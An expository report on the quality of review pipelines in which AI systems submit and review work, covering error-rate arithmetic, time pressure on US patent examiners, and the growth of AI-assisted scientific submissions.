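# Oversight quality when both the submitters and the reviewers are automated

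## How a review pipeline works and how its errors are counted

In a review pipeline, one party submits work and another decides whether to accept it. Patent offices, scientific journals and conferences, software projects and AI developers all run such pipelines. People did both jobs for most of the pipelines' history, but AI systems now produce many of the submissions and do a growing part of the reviewing. Most of these systems are large language models (LLMs), which learn from text to read and write language and code.

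Review pipelines work in much the same way everywhere. A submitter hands in work, and a reviewer spends a limited amount of effort checking it. Either may be a person or an AI system. The reviewer then accepts or rejects the work, or advises whoever makes that decision. Accepted work goes into use, and rejected work goes back to the submitter. Some wrong decisions come to light later, when someone relies on the work and it fails. Others are never discovered, which makes errors hard to count. A pipeline's records list the items it accepted but don't show which of them it should have rejected.

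### Four settings

A United States patent application describes an invention and sets out claims, which define the limits of the legal right the applicant wants. A supervisor assigns it, usually at random, to one of eight to fifteen examiners who work on the same technology. The examiner searches the prior art, meaning the earlier patents and publications that determine whether the invention is new, then writes a letter allowing or rejecting the claims. The applicant can amend the claims or dispute a rejection before the final decision. An application may wait years for that decision, but the examiner spends only nineteen hours on it on average, according to *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2014). In fiscal year 2024 the patent office had 8,944 examiners for about 527,000 new applications, or roughly 59 each, and granted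 around 365,000 patents, according to *GAO Report Confirms Systemic Patent Quality Issues at USPTO* (2025), a commentary on the advocacy site Patent Progress. A mistaken grant may be discovered only when someone challenges the patent in court.

In scientific peer review, several experts comment on a paper and an editor or committee chair decides. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the two-phase review at the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI-26). In the first phase, at least two human reviewers read each paper, and senior committee members chose which papers went on. Those papers received further reviews, and their authors could reply before the final decision. The process needed more than 28,000 committee members. If everyone who reviews a paper misses a flaw, it may still come out when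 another group tries to build on the result.

Code review works on pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's source code. Other contributors can comment on a pull request before somebody merges it into the shared version. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) observe that AI agents such as Devin and OpenAI Codex now open pull requests, tools such as CodeRabbit review them, and some agents do both. They call review "closed-loop" when AI is on both sides, but note that a person may also have reviewed the same change without that review appearing in their data. A missed bug is discovered when the program breaks or when an attacker finds it first.

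The fourth setting is the training of AI models. The model being trained answers many prompts, and an LLM judge (a language model that scores or approves the output of another model or a person) scores each answer. Training then adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Here, an answer counts as accepted when its score is high enough for training to reinforce it. People read few of these answers, so they may first notice a judge's repeated mistake as a recurring fault in the finished model.

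### Two error rates and a defect rate

A submission is unsound if the reviewer should refuse it under the pipeline's own standard. Examples include a patent application for something already known and a code change that breaks a feature it should leave alone. The false acceptance rate is the share of unsound submissions that the reviewer accepts. The false rejection rate is the share of sound submissions that the reviewer refuses.

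Both rates describe the reviewer. The people who use a pipeline's output depend instead on the defect rate, the share of accepted work that is unsound. A company deciding whether it must respect a patent, or a scientist building on a published result, sees only accepted work, so the defect rate is the chance that the patent or result is unsound.

Suppose 10,000 submissions arrive and 20% are unsound. The reviewer accepts 30% of the unsound ones and 90% of the sound ones. Later, submissions rise to 50,000 and 60% are unsound, but the reviewer's acceptance rate for each kind stays the same.

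| | At first | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Unsound submissions | 2,000 | 30,000 |
| Unsound and accepted (30%) | 600 | 9,000 |
| Sound and accepted (90%) | 7,200 | 18,000 |
| All accepted work | 7,800 | 27,000 |
| Defect rate among accepted work | 7.7% | 33% |

The share of accepted items that are unsound rises from one in thirteen to one in three, although the reviewer's accuracy has not changed. With the original mix of sound and unsound submissions, the fivefold increase in volume to 50,000 would have put 3,000 unsound items into circulation and left the defect rate at 7.7%. The worse mix accounts for the remaining unsound items and for the entire rise in the defect rate. The overall acceptance rate falls from 78% to 54%, so an outsider who watches only that number might conclude that review has become stricter.

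The general formula needs three quantities. Write *p* for the unsound share of submissions, *a* for the false acceptance rate and *r* for the false rejection rate. Then

defect rate = *p* × *a* / (*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *r*)).

The relation is easier to see in odds, the ratio of unsound to sound items. The odds among accepted work equal the odds among submissions multiplied by *a*/(1 − *r*). For this reviewer the multiplier is 0.3/0.9, or one third, regardless of the mix of submissions. Odds of 1 to 4 among submissions become 1 to 12 among accepted work (a defect rate of 7.7%), and odds of 3 to 2 become 1 to 2. To restore the 7.7% defect rate in the later situation while still passing 90% of sound work, the reviewer would have to cut the false acceptance rate from 30% to 5%. The example is also optimistic in assuming that each item still gets the same attention. Volume is rising (AAAI's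 initial submissions roughly doubled in a year, to more than 30,000), and five times the work for the same staff would normally mean less time for each item.

Published figures about review pipelines often do not measure these three rates. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026), a study of 3,109 pull requests, found that projects merged 45.20% of the changes reviewed only by AI tools, compared with 68.37% of those reviewed only by people. The lower acceptance rate could result from stricter reviewing, weaker submissions, or comments so unhelpful that submitters gave up. The study leans towards the last explanation, because much of the AI feedback on the unmerged changes gave submitters little to act on. Calculating an error rate of either kind would require a separate finding about which changes were unsound.

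Court records come closer to a defect rate, but they cover an unusual sample. In 2025, GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, cited a study in which about 40% of litigated patents turned out to be invalid, and cautioned that these patents might not be representative. Owners and challengers choose which patents to fight over, and most patents never reach court.

A rate can also be reported with the wrong denominator. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 230 sources, summarizes a benchmark called MLReplicate in which an automated reviewer accepted 10 of 37 papers by AI agents. It says that 59% of the accepted papers contained fabricated or unsupported claims. No whole number out of 10 gives 59%, but 22 out of 37 does, so the percentage may describe all 37 submissions. It would then be *p* in the notation above, and the defect rate would be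 unknown.

All of these counts require a standard that somebody can apply, and peer review only partly has one. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, sorted ten common review criteria by whether a reviewer can establish the right answer by the time a decision is due. Only one, completeness of reporting, was relatively reliable. Five were limited, including technical correctness and reproducibility, because some flaws are visible at once but deeper ones may take later scrutiny to find. For the other four, which include novelty and significance, they hold that no reliable answer exists at that point. It therefore makes sense to call accepting a paper with a wrong proof a false acceptance, but much less sense to use the term for a paper that turned out to be unimportant. Patent law defines novelty more narrowly, so that a claim fails if a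 single earlier publication or patent covers it. That makes the question answerable in principle, provided the examiner finds the document.

### What happens when the reviewer finds nothing

Every pipeline needs a rule for when the reviewer has no firm view. Acceptance by default passes work unless the reviewer states a valid reason to refuse it, while refusal by default fails work unless someone makes a positive case for it.

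In US patent examination, acceptance is the default. The law presumes that an application meets the requirements when it is filed, and the patent office must show otherwise. The Federal Circuit stated in *In Re Hans Oetiker* (1992) that if the examiner does not make an initial case against patentability, "without more the applicant is entitled to grant of the patent". If the examiner does make that case, the applicant answers it, and the decision then rests on the balance of the whole record. According to a concurring opinion in the same case, the applicant also gets the patent if the evidence is evenly balanced. An examiner who runs out of time before finding the decisive document therefore has no ground for refusal, which makes hurried examiners more likely to grant patents.

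Selective journals and conferences reject papers by default. An editor can turn a paper down without proving it wrong, and a paper that nobody recommends is not published. Wang, Spinde and colleagues suggest that competition for places may make decision-makers more cautious about uncertain work, and that negative remarks can weigh more than positive ones.

In code review, whether an unreviewed change gets in depends on the project's settings. A pull request that everyone ignores is refused by default, because merging takes a deliberate act. But a project can let contributors merge their own changes without anyone's approval. Even a required approval may not cover the code that is finally merged. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a case study of a financial technology startup, points out that the code-hosting platform GitHub can cancel an approval when the code changes afterwards, but only where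 the project's protection rules apply. Elsewhere, an approval can remain in force after the code changes, and the later edits pass by default.

A developer who writes instructions for an LLM judge chooses whether it accepts or refuses by default, often without naming the rule. A judge that starts from full marks and deducts points for each fault accepts by default, while one that must first confirm that the answer matches a known solution refuses by default.

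When the reviewer can't check every submission, accepting the rest by default harms users, while refusing them by default harms submitters. If the reviewer gets through only half of the first 10,000 submissions, picked without regard to quality, the default settles the other half. Under acceptance by default, 1,300 unsound items get in and the defect rate rises from 7.7% to 14.6%. Under refusal by default, only 300 get in and the defect rate stays at 7.7%, but the pipeline turns away 4,400 of the 8,000 sound submissions. Errors from acceptance by default are also more likely to go unnoticed, because a user who relies on a bad item may not know it, whereas submitters who lose out tend to complain.

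### How much authority an automated reviewer has

"AI review" covers arrangements that give AI very different amounts of authority. In those that give it the least, AI advises and a person decides. In the US patent office's *Automated Search Pilot Program*, now closed to new applications, an AI tool listed up to ten possibly relevant documents, in order of relevance, before the examiner started work. The examiner treated the list like other documents in the office's search files and did not have to cite anything on it. At the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), an AI system suggested improvements to reviewers' draft reports. Wang, Li and colleagues describe a randomized trial in which 18,946 of 44,831 reports received this feedback and reviewers revised 5,031 of those. The system did not write official reviews or change scores.

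The patent office has so far kept examination at this degree. Snell & Wilmer's *Inside the USPTO's AI Rollout* (2026), a law firm's account of an April webinar, reported that examiners could not yet use generative AI for official examination and would still make the final decisions when using the planned tools. Graham's *USPTO looks to AI agents to ease examiner workloads* (2026) reported that by October the acting commissioner for patents, Barry Schindler, was arguing that AI agents used by examiners could shorten review to one year.

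At the next level up, AI issues an official opinion that enters the record alongside those of human reviewers. AAAI-26 did this for all 22,977 papers that reached full review. Each received one clearly labelled AI review, which the system produced in less than a day for less than one dollar per paper. The review carried no score or recommendation and replaced no human reviewer, but the senior members who made the decisions could read it. Of the committee members who answered a survey, 13.8% said the AI review had changed their view of a paper, and 55.6% said it had not. *Who Approved This?* reports a similar arrangement for software at the AI company Anthropic, where review agents comment on nearly every internal pull request but do not approve any.

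An AI reviewer has the most authority when it makes the decision itself. GitHub's reviewer agent can approve a pull request, and the change can then be merged if the project's rules require nothing more. An LLM judge used in model training usually has this authority too, because its score is used to update the model without a person checking it first.

These degrees determine whose error rate matters. When the AI decides, the pipeline's false acceptance rate is the AI's own, but when it only advises a person, the rate has to be measured for the two together. The AI's influence on the outcome can also differ from its formal authority. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in popular software projects and found that 84.0% had either no recorded review or reviews by agents only. Maintainers may have read some of these without commenting,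 but the record contains no human judgement of them whose accuracy could be checked.

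## What time pressure does to patent examiners

The US patent office gives examiners a set number of hours per application and cuts those hours when it promotes them. Researchers can therefore compare the same examiner's decisions with more and less time, under the same legal standard.

### The steps of an examination

Examiners spend an average of nineteen hours on an application, from the first reading to the final decision. *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2019) puts the average at eighteen. The examiner starts with the description of the invention, the claims and the prior art that the applicant has disclosed, as US law requires. Some defects are visible without a search. The invention may be something that the law doesn't allow anyone to patent, it may have no use, or the applicant may not have described it fully enough.

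The examiner then searches for prior art that the applicant did not mention, and tests the claims for novelty and obviousness. A claim lacks novelty if a single earlier document covers it. A claim is obvious if someone with ordinary skill in the field could have seen how to get from earlier work to the invention. Suppose an applicant claims an umbrella with a rechargeable lamp in the handle. One old catalogue showing such an umbrella defeats the claim for lack of novelty. If no such document turns up, the examiner might start from an umbrella with a hollow handle, find a second document describing a small enough lamp, and explain why a skilled person would have thought of putting one inside the other.

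Obviousness takes the longest to establish because the examiner needs several documents and an argument that connects them. It is also the most common ground for rejection. In Frakes and Wasserman's data, examiners rejected at least one claim as obvious in 72% of applications, compared with 56% for lack of novelty, 35% for inadequate description and 11% for other grounds, such as having no use.

The examiner's first letter usually rejects some or all of the claims. The examiner then often interviews the applicant's lawyer, and must work through the applicant's reply before allowing the patent or issuing a "final" rejection. The applicant can still appeal a final rejection or file again.

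Refusing a patent takes more work than granting one at each of these points. Because granting is the default, an examiner who can't state a ground for refusal must grant the patent. A notice of allowance needs almost no justification, and Frakes and Wasserman point out that it takes less time to write than even a vague rejection. A weak rejection also creates more work later, because the applicant will answer it. They therefore predicted that time pressure would push examiners towards granting, rather than cause random mistakes in both directions.

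The office enforces its time limits through a quota, which it checks every two weeks. Examiners earn up to two credits per application, historically for the first letter and for the final disposal of the case. Allowing a patent disposes of the case at once, but after a rejection the examiner may have to wait for the applicant to abandon the application.

### Following examiners through promotions

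Patent examiners work on the federal government's General Schedule (GS) pay scale, and most of those in the study were graded GS-7 to GS-14. Each promotion reduces the hours an examiner is allotted per application by roughly 10 to 15%. The allotment also depends on the field. An examiner at GS-7 has 45.1 hours for an artificial intelligence invention and 19.7 for a compound tool. The office has left most of these allotments largely unchanged since 1976, apart from adding two hours to every application in 2010.

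Frakes and Wasserman collected the records of all 1.4 million standard patent applications filed from March 2001 onward that had a final outcome by July 2012. They matched these to about 9,000 examiners, using staff lists obtained through freedom of information requests. They compared each examiner's work across grades, so that lasting differences between strict and lenient examiners would not affect the results, and adjusted for the calendar year. Supervisors assign applications more or less at random, so promoted examiners are unlikely to have received better ones.

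The table shows the allotted hours and the main results from the study's 2017 published version. The last three columns give changes in percentage points relative to the same examiner at GS-7.

| Grade | Hours: artificial intelligence | Hours: compound tools | Grant rate | Grant rate, adjusted for years of experience | Share of patents also allowed in both Europe and Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
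| GS-7 | 45.1 | 19.7 | – | – | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | 17.3 | +3.8 | +2.6 | −2.4 |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | 15.3 | +7.7 | +3.3 | −4.8 |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | 13.8 | +11.5 | +4.9 | −5.6 |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | 12.0 | +14.8 | +6.6 | −6.3 |
| GS-13, may sign first letters | 25.3 | 11.0 | +16.8 | +8.4 | −6.5 |
| GS-14 | 23.4 | 10.2 | +18.6 | +10.3 | −7.0 |

By GS-14 an examiner has about half the time and grants 10 to 19 percentage points more of the applications, depending on how the calculation treats experience. This is a large change, given an average grant rate of 68% over the whole period. Obviousness fell by 5 points as a share of the grounds for rejection, from an average of 45%. The share of earlier documents on granted patents that came from the examiner rather than the applicant fell by 2 to 5 points, from an average of 55%. Frakes and Wasserman call this a crude measure of searching, and it leaves out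 refused applications.

Frakes and Wasserman's 2014 working paper gave the range as 9 to 19 points, and the published article barely changed it. The working paper's lowest estimate, 9.3 points, came from following only examiners who rose from GS-7 to GS-14. The same calculation gives 10.4 points in the published article. The highest estimate went from 19.0 to 18.6.

The timing of the increases in grant rates fits a shortage of hours better than most other explanations. Grant rates jump when an examiner is promoted, then drift down while the examiner stays at that grade. Examiners with nine or more years at GS-14 grant at a rate over 5 percentage points lower than when they reached that grade. If examiners became more lenient with age, their grant rates would climb steadily. Higher pay is also an unlikely cause, because grant rates do not rise when examiners get raises within a grade, which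 leave their hours unchanged.

Frakes and Wasserman also checked whether applicants had already filed in Europe or Japan, which examiners can't influence. This did not vary meaningfully with the examiner's grade. Grant rates rose with promotion in all 37 fields of technology they analyzed separately, although in a few fields rates fell temporarily after the first promotion.

These results also explain an earlier finding by Mark Lemley and Bhaven Sampat, who studied 10,000 applications filed in January 2001 and found that more experienced examiners granted more patents. Lemley and Sampat had no data on pay grades, so they couldn't separate the effect of experience from the effect of having less time per application after a promotion. With grade held constant, Frakes and Wasserman found that grant rates rise in an examiner's first few years and then fall back to their starting level. One possible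 reason is that examiners learn to build better rejections, until the next promotion leaves them less time for them.

### How sound the extra patents were

Frakes and Wasserman assume that examiners who have enough time will, on average, decide correctly. Without that assumption, a higher grant rate would not by itself show more errors, because examiners with plenty of time might refuse sound applications, and cutting their hours would then correct a mistake.

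Frakes and Wasserman estimate that the patent office's grant rate would fall by about 14 points, from 68% to 54%, if every examiner had as much time per application as a GS-7 examiner. Suppose that GS-7 examiners make no mistakes, so that 54% of applications are sound and 46% are unsound. A GS-14 examiner whose grant rate is 18.6 points higher then accepts 40% of the unsound applications, and about 26% of the patents this examiner grants are unsound. With the smaller estimate of 10.3 points, those figures are 22% and 16%. These results are rough, because GS-7 examiners certainly grant some unsound applications and reject some sound ones. The study can't count those mistakes because it measures only how decisions change when examiners have less time.

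The 2014 version used renewals and citations to assess the extra patents. US patent owners must pay fees to keep a patent in force, and after four years the renewal rate was 22 points lower for patents from GS-14 examiners than for those from GS-7 examiners. The evidence from citations by later patents was weaker, since patents from several of the middle grades received more citations than those from GS-7, and the difference at GS-14 was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither measure is strong evidence about validity, because owners can profit greatly from a patent on something obvious or find that a valid one is worthless.

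The published version instead uses decisions by the European and Japanese patent offices, which apply broadly similar rules to those in the United States and spend more on each application. Frakes and Wasserman took about 172,000 US patents whose owners had also applied to both offices. For 44% of these inventions, both foreign offices had allowed the application. That share was 7 percentage points lower for patents granted by GS-14 examiners than for those granted by GS-7 examiners.

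That 7-point fall understates how weak the extra patents are, because the average also includes patents that an examiner with more time would have granted. If the grant rate rises from 54% to about 73%, the extra patents make up roughly a quarter of the new total. To pull the average down by 7 points, they must succeed abroad about 27 points less often than the others. The smaller estimate implies fewer extra patents, so the gap would have to be about 44 points. This arithmetic assumes that grants rose by the same amount for inventions filed abroad as for all inventions, which may not be true.

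The foreign offices are an imperfect check because they may refuse an invention if their standards differ or if the applicant pursued different claims there. But a constant difference in standards would lower the success rate equally for patents granted by examiners of every grade, so it can't explain why the rate falls as examiners are promoted. Frakes and Wasserman conclude that the extra patents are more questionable than the typical patent, but they don't claim that a court would find each of them invalid.

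The two researchers later applied the same approach to pharmaceuticals, where a weak patent can keep a drug's price high by delaying competition. They studied secondary patents, which cover features such as a drug's formulation instead of its active ingredient, and again checked whether the European office had allowed the matching application. They concluded that short examination times were leading the US office to issue weak patents in this field too.

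### Less time or less supervision

Promotion changes how much supervision examiners get as well as how much time. Up to GS-13, a more senior examiner must approve the decision. At the second stage of GS-13, examiners may sign first letters themselves, and at GS-14 they may sign everything. Perhaps promoted examiners grant more patents because nobody is checking their decisions.

But the grant rate starts to rise well before these formal changes. In the table, 14.8 of the 18.6 points come from promotions up to the first stage of GS-13, when examiners lose hours but still need approval for every decision. After adjusting for experience, the figure is 6.6 of 10.3 points. Changes in the signing rules can therefore account for at most about a fifth to a third of the total increase.

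Supervisors might also relax informally as an examiner gains seniority, which would affect the earlier promotions too. Frakes and Wasserman acknowledge that they can't rule this out, but give two reasons to doubt it. First, obviousness rejections, which take the most time, decline the most, whereas an examiner who was simply making less effort could cut back on any kind. Second, the grant rate falls again in the years after each promotion. Supervision could produce this pattern only if supervisors relaxed their checks at each promotion and then gradually tightened them.

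Both arguments are plausible, but neither is based on a direct measurement of supervision. The study also uses the hours the office allots, not the hours examiners work. A trial that gave randomly chosen examiners more time without changing their grade or supervision would distinguish between the explanations.

### Weak patents that examiners recognize

Too little time could lead examiners to grant unsound patents in two ways. They might not notice that an application is weak, or they might notice but still be unable to build a case against it. In *Why weak patents?*, Lei and Wright (2017) tested whether examiners can tell weak applications from strong ones.

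Like Frakes and Wasserman, they used the outcomes of related applications at the European office to judge which US patents were weak. To measure search effort, they needed to know how much relevant prior art an examiner could have found, since inventions in crowded fields have more. They estimated this with latent semantic analysis, a statistical method that identifies documents on similar subjects from the words they use. US examiners searched harder on the patents that were weaker by the European measure, which suggests that they could tell weak applications from strong ones.

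If examiners recognize weak applications and still grant them, the rules they work under may explain why. In an earlier conference version, *Why Weak Patents?*, Lei and Wright (2009) contrasted two explanations for weak patents, examiners' ignorance and a tilt towards the applicant, whom the office treated as its "customer". An examiner who suspects that an invention is obvious still has to prove it with documents.

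This finding can be reconciled with the effect of time pressure. Under Frakes and Wasserman's explanation, examiners may suspect that an application is weak but run out of time to turn that suspicion into a written rejection.

The two studies suggest different remedies. If examiners fail to notice weak applications, better search tools should help a great deal. If they notice but can't assemble the argument for refusal, a tool that only lists more documents will help less and may give them more to read. More hours would help in either case. Shifting the burden of proof to applicants would too, but it would also make examiners refuse more sound applications.

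### Whether more time would pay for itself

Even if hurried examiners grant unsound patents, preventing those mistakes might cost more than it saves, as Mark Lemley argued in "Rational Ignorance at the Patent Office" (2001). Very few patents end up in court, so most of the money spent on more careful examination would go to patents that nobody will ever dispute. It could be cheaper for the office to stay somewhat ignorant and leave the courts to examine the few that matter. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, explains that Lemley identified the right trade-offs but had to guess some of the quantities.

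Frakes and Wasserman replaced several of those guesses with estimates from their own data. In a 2018 summary on the patent law blog Patently-O, they estimated that doubling examination time would cost about $660 million a year in additional staff and save more than $900 million a year in the costs of litigation and of pursuing applications. In the 2019 article, whose title alludes to Lemley's, they concluded that society would do better to spend more on examination than to rely on courts to remove invalid patents afterwards.

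The savings estimate relies on their earlier result that examiners with more time grant fewer unsound patents, so it isn't independent evidence for that result. The savings could be a quarter lower and the extra time would still roughly pay for itself. But if the change in signing rules explains all of the rise at the top two promotions, and the savings shrink in proportion, most or all of that margin disappears. However, the $900 million leaves out any benefit to competitors and consumers from having fewer unsound patents in force. Those gains could be larger than the legal savings, but they are much harder to estimate.

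Some patent practitioners reject the premise that the office issues too many bad patents. A critic quoted in IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out 'Bad Patents'* (2019) argued that more than 90% of patents are never litigated, licensed or used commercially, while challengers may spend over $1 million to invalidate one that is. The critic said that "only an irrational person would believe it possible to achieve perfection" for the $10,000 to $20,000 spent on an application. In this view, challenge procedures also fail to account for the presumption that a granted patent is valid.

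The criticism is a good reason not to judge examiners by what happens in court, because a challenger with enough money may find a document that no examiner could have found in nineteen hours. The criticism has less force against Frakes and Wasserman, whose main evidence compares examiners with themselves and uses decisions by other patent offices. Their proposal requires only that the extra hours prevent enough mistakes to cover their cost.

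A separate difficulty is that slower examination harms applicants with sound inventions. The discussant of the 2014 paper made a related point in Written Description's *Frakes & Wasserman on Time-Crunched Patent Examiners* (2014): the effect on grant rates is not enough to decide whether society would be better off. Frakes and Wasserman describe the trade-off with a budget constraint. If the office has a budget *R*, spends *a* hours on each application and pays *h* dollars per hour, it can process at most

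*x* = *R* / (*a* × *h*)

applications. Doubling *a* without increasing *R* halves *x*, and the unexamined applications pile up. The $660 million is the price of avoiding this by hiring more staff. Frakes and Wasserman add that an office may lean too far towards speed, because anyone can count the applications it has processed, while the quality of its decisions is hard to see.

### The backlog drive of 2025 and 2026

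The US patent office has recently done the opposite of what Frakes and Wasserman recommend. The number of applications waiting for a first decision grew from 522,149 in 2018 to 788,229 in September 2025, according to *USPTO Update* (2025), a summary by the law firm Sughrue Mion. To reduce this backlog, the office cut the time it allots to examiners.

GAO's *Intellectual Property* (April 2025) reported examiners' concerns that they had too little time and that the patent office put output before quality. The office gave quality more weight in examiners' performance appraisals in fiscal year 2021, but GAO found that the office had not evaluated whether the change improved patents.

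The newest figures come from GAO's *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office*, published on 5 November 2026. The backlog peaked at about 838,000 applications in January 2025 and had fallen to about 756,000 by August 2026. Over the same period, the average wait for a final decision rose by 11%. The wait can rise while the backlog falls because the backlog counts only applications that have not yet had a first decision. Clearing old cases may also raise the average wait, since those cases have already waited for years. To speed up the work, the office has required examiners to review more applications, reduced their training and expanded its use of AI search tools.

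The share of examiners who leave each year has also risen, from 2.9% in fiscal year 2020 to 7.6% in fiscal year 2025, and it was still 7.6% in the twelve months to August 2026. The office wants to reduce the backlog to below 599,000. At the average pace since January 2025, that would take about three years, but GAO projects that the office is unlikely to get there before 2031 unless fewer examiners leave.

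GAO's evidence about quality comes from interviews. The examiners' union, former officials and others told GAO that heavier workloads and less training could make examination worse and keep attrition high. They know the work well, but the union has an interest in lighter workloads, and interviews do not measure how many unsound patents the office is granting. The USPTO, by contrast, announced in an April 2026 press release that the backlog had fallen to 776,995 "while improving quality".

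Frakes and Wasserman's results support the critics' view that examiners with less time for each application will probably grant more of them, and that the additional patents will probably be weaker. The size of the effect is harder to predict. Their estimates come from promotions between 2001 and 2012, when examiners lost about a tenth of their allotted time with each promotion while most of their colleagues lost none. An office-wide cut, combined with less training and new search tools, could have a larger or smaller effect.

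How higher attrition affects quality is even less clear. New recruits at low grades get more hours per application than the senior examiners they replace, and Frakes and Wasserman argue that their findings challenge the common belief that keeping experienced examiners is vital to patent quality. But they also found that long experience within a grade makes examiners stricter, and examiners who leave early don't gain that experience.

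## What cheap, automated submissions do to review

Frakes and Wasserman studied patent examiners whose time per application shrank while the applications stayed much the same. AI adds a different pressure by reducing the work needed to produce a submission. Each reviewer then faces more submissions, and a larger share of them is weak because people also submit work that was not worth writing up before. Polished writing also takes less effort than it used to, so it is weaker evidence of care in the rest of the work.

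### How fast submissions are growing

Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *More Versus Better*, used the internal records of the management journal *Organization Science* to examine all 6,957 first submissions from January 2021 to February 2026. They ran each abstract through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates how much of a text AI wrote. The journal received 42% more submissions between January 2024 and November 2025 than between January 2022 and November 2023. They call the earlier period "before ChatGPT", but half of it came after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. A comparison with a period entirely before the release would probably show a larger rise.

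Submissions with little or no AI writing fell over the same years, so AI-assisted papers more than account for the growth. That does not prove that those papers exist because of AI, since some authors would have written them anyway and used AI only for the prose. Career incentives also matter, since business schools that had responded most strongly to a 2005 ranking based on publication counts increased their AI-assisted submissions more than similar schools did.

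Machine-learning conferences have grown faster. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate by Knight (2026) that ICLR's submissions grew by 25% a year before ChatGPT and 59% a year afterwards. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026) report in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* that reviewers rated 40,458 papers for the 2027 conference, 115% more than the year before. That is about 14,000 more papers than the earlier trend would have produced. Arbuzov and colleagues mention AI writing tools as a common explanation but say their data can't test it. Interest in AI research has also grown, so ICLR's growth is harder to attribute to AI tools than a management journal's.

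Other venues have seen similar jumps. *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (Jessica, 2026) cites reports that one submission round of the language-technology conference ACL grew from about 10,000 papers to more than 17,000. The journal TMLR used to receive 500 papers in about 60 days and now receives that many in 19.

Systems that write whole papers could push these numbers much higher. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chose its own research questions, ran experiments and wrote 166 papers without human help. According to *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (2026), it started on 12 February 2026 and ran for more than 417 hours. That is about one paper every two and a half hours. If each paper needed three reviews of three hours, reviewing it would take nine hours, nearly four times as long as producing it.

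### The dispute over whether AI causes the growth

The best-known estimate of AI's effect on individual researchers comes from *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers analyzed 2.1 million preprints, papers posted online before peer review, from January 2018 to June 2024. They used a program to look for signs of LLM writing in the abstracts and treated each author's first flagged paper as the start of LLM use. After that point, these authors posted 36.2% more papers on arXiv than similar authors who had not adopted LLMs, and 52.9% and 59.8% more on two other preprint servers. The researchers did not claim that LLMs caused the increase.

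*Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet, 2026) showed that this way of dating adoption produces an increase even when nothing has changed. Suppose the LLM detector flags papers at random. The month before an author's first flagged paper has no flagged papers by definition, and such months tend to be ones in which the author posted little. Normal output afterward therefore looks like a rise. In the simplest case, if the detector flags a share *p* of papers, the false increase is 1/(1 − *p*) − 1. The detector flagged 14.7% of papers at its usual setting, which would give a false increase of 17%.

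Renault and his co-authors then replaced the detector with signals unrelated to LLMs. Their replication of the arXiv analysis gave an average rise of about 43%. Flagging common words such as "data" gave about 45%, and random flags about 35%. The original detector gave about 12% when they applied it to a period before ChatGPT.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, agreed that the problem is real but argued that it explains only part of the increase. When they assigned flags at random at the same rate as their detector, the rise was still about 13% larger with the detector's flags. They also tried four designs that avoid the problem. In one, they identified LLM users from those users' 2023 papers and found that their output rose by 17% between early 2022 and early 2024, or 25% with a stricter detector setting, but this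 design had no control group. In another, they found a rise of about 7% using a control group that included future LLM users, which should make the estimate too low. They found no effect when they ran the same tests on data from before ChatGPT.

LLM use is therefore probably associated with higher output, but by less than the 36% originally reported for arXiv. Neither side has shown that one causes the other, and the data end before systems such as FARS existed. Reviewers have to deal with the additional papers whatever the cause, but the cause matters more when choosing a remedy. If universities reward publication counts, restricting AI writing would leave that incentive in place.

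### Weaker work and smoother prose

Editors at *Organization Science* rejected first submissions made after ChatGPT's release far more often when the abstract was mostly AI-written.

| AI score of the abstract | Submissions | Rejected without review | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Over 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

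When Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author, the link between AI writing and rejection was no longer statistically significant. Heavy AI use may therefore be more common among authors whose papers editors would have rejected anyway. This fits the idea that AI brings in more weak submissions by making papers easier to write, and gives less support to the idea that AI makes a given author's work worse.

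Fully automated papers did poorly too. Wang and colleagues report that volunteers wrote 282 reviews of 140 FARS papers, with an average score of 3.17 on a scale like ICLR's, where 6 means marginally above the acceptance threshold. Only 16 papers (11.4%) averaged at least 6. If a reviewer cut the odds of a bad paper to a third, as in the first section's example, 72% of the accepted papers would still average below 6. The scale is a strict test, however, because Tang and colleagues designed FARS to produce narrow findings, including negative results, instead of polished conference papers.

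Prose used to help reviewers sort strong papers from weak ones. Kusumegi and colleagues measured the complexity of abstracts with the Flesch score, which is based on sentence length and syllable counts, and checked which preprints had reached a journal or conference by June 2024. More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of LLM use, but a lower chance among LLM-assisted papers. They found the same reversal in reviewers' scores at ICLR 2024, an important check because many recent preprints had not yet had time to be published.

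Gartenberg and colleagues use the same Flesch score and agree that AI-assisted abstracts are more complex, but they consider complex writing bad rather than good. At ICLR, criticisms of clarity fell from 24% of reviewers' critical points in 2020–2022 to 10% in 2027, according to *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026). Clearer papers or a change in how reviewers write their reports could explain this.

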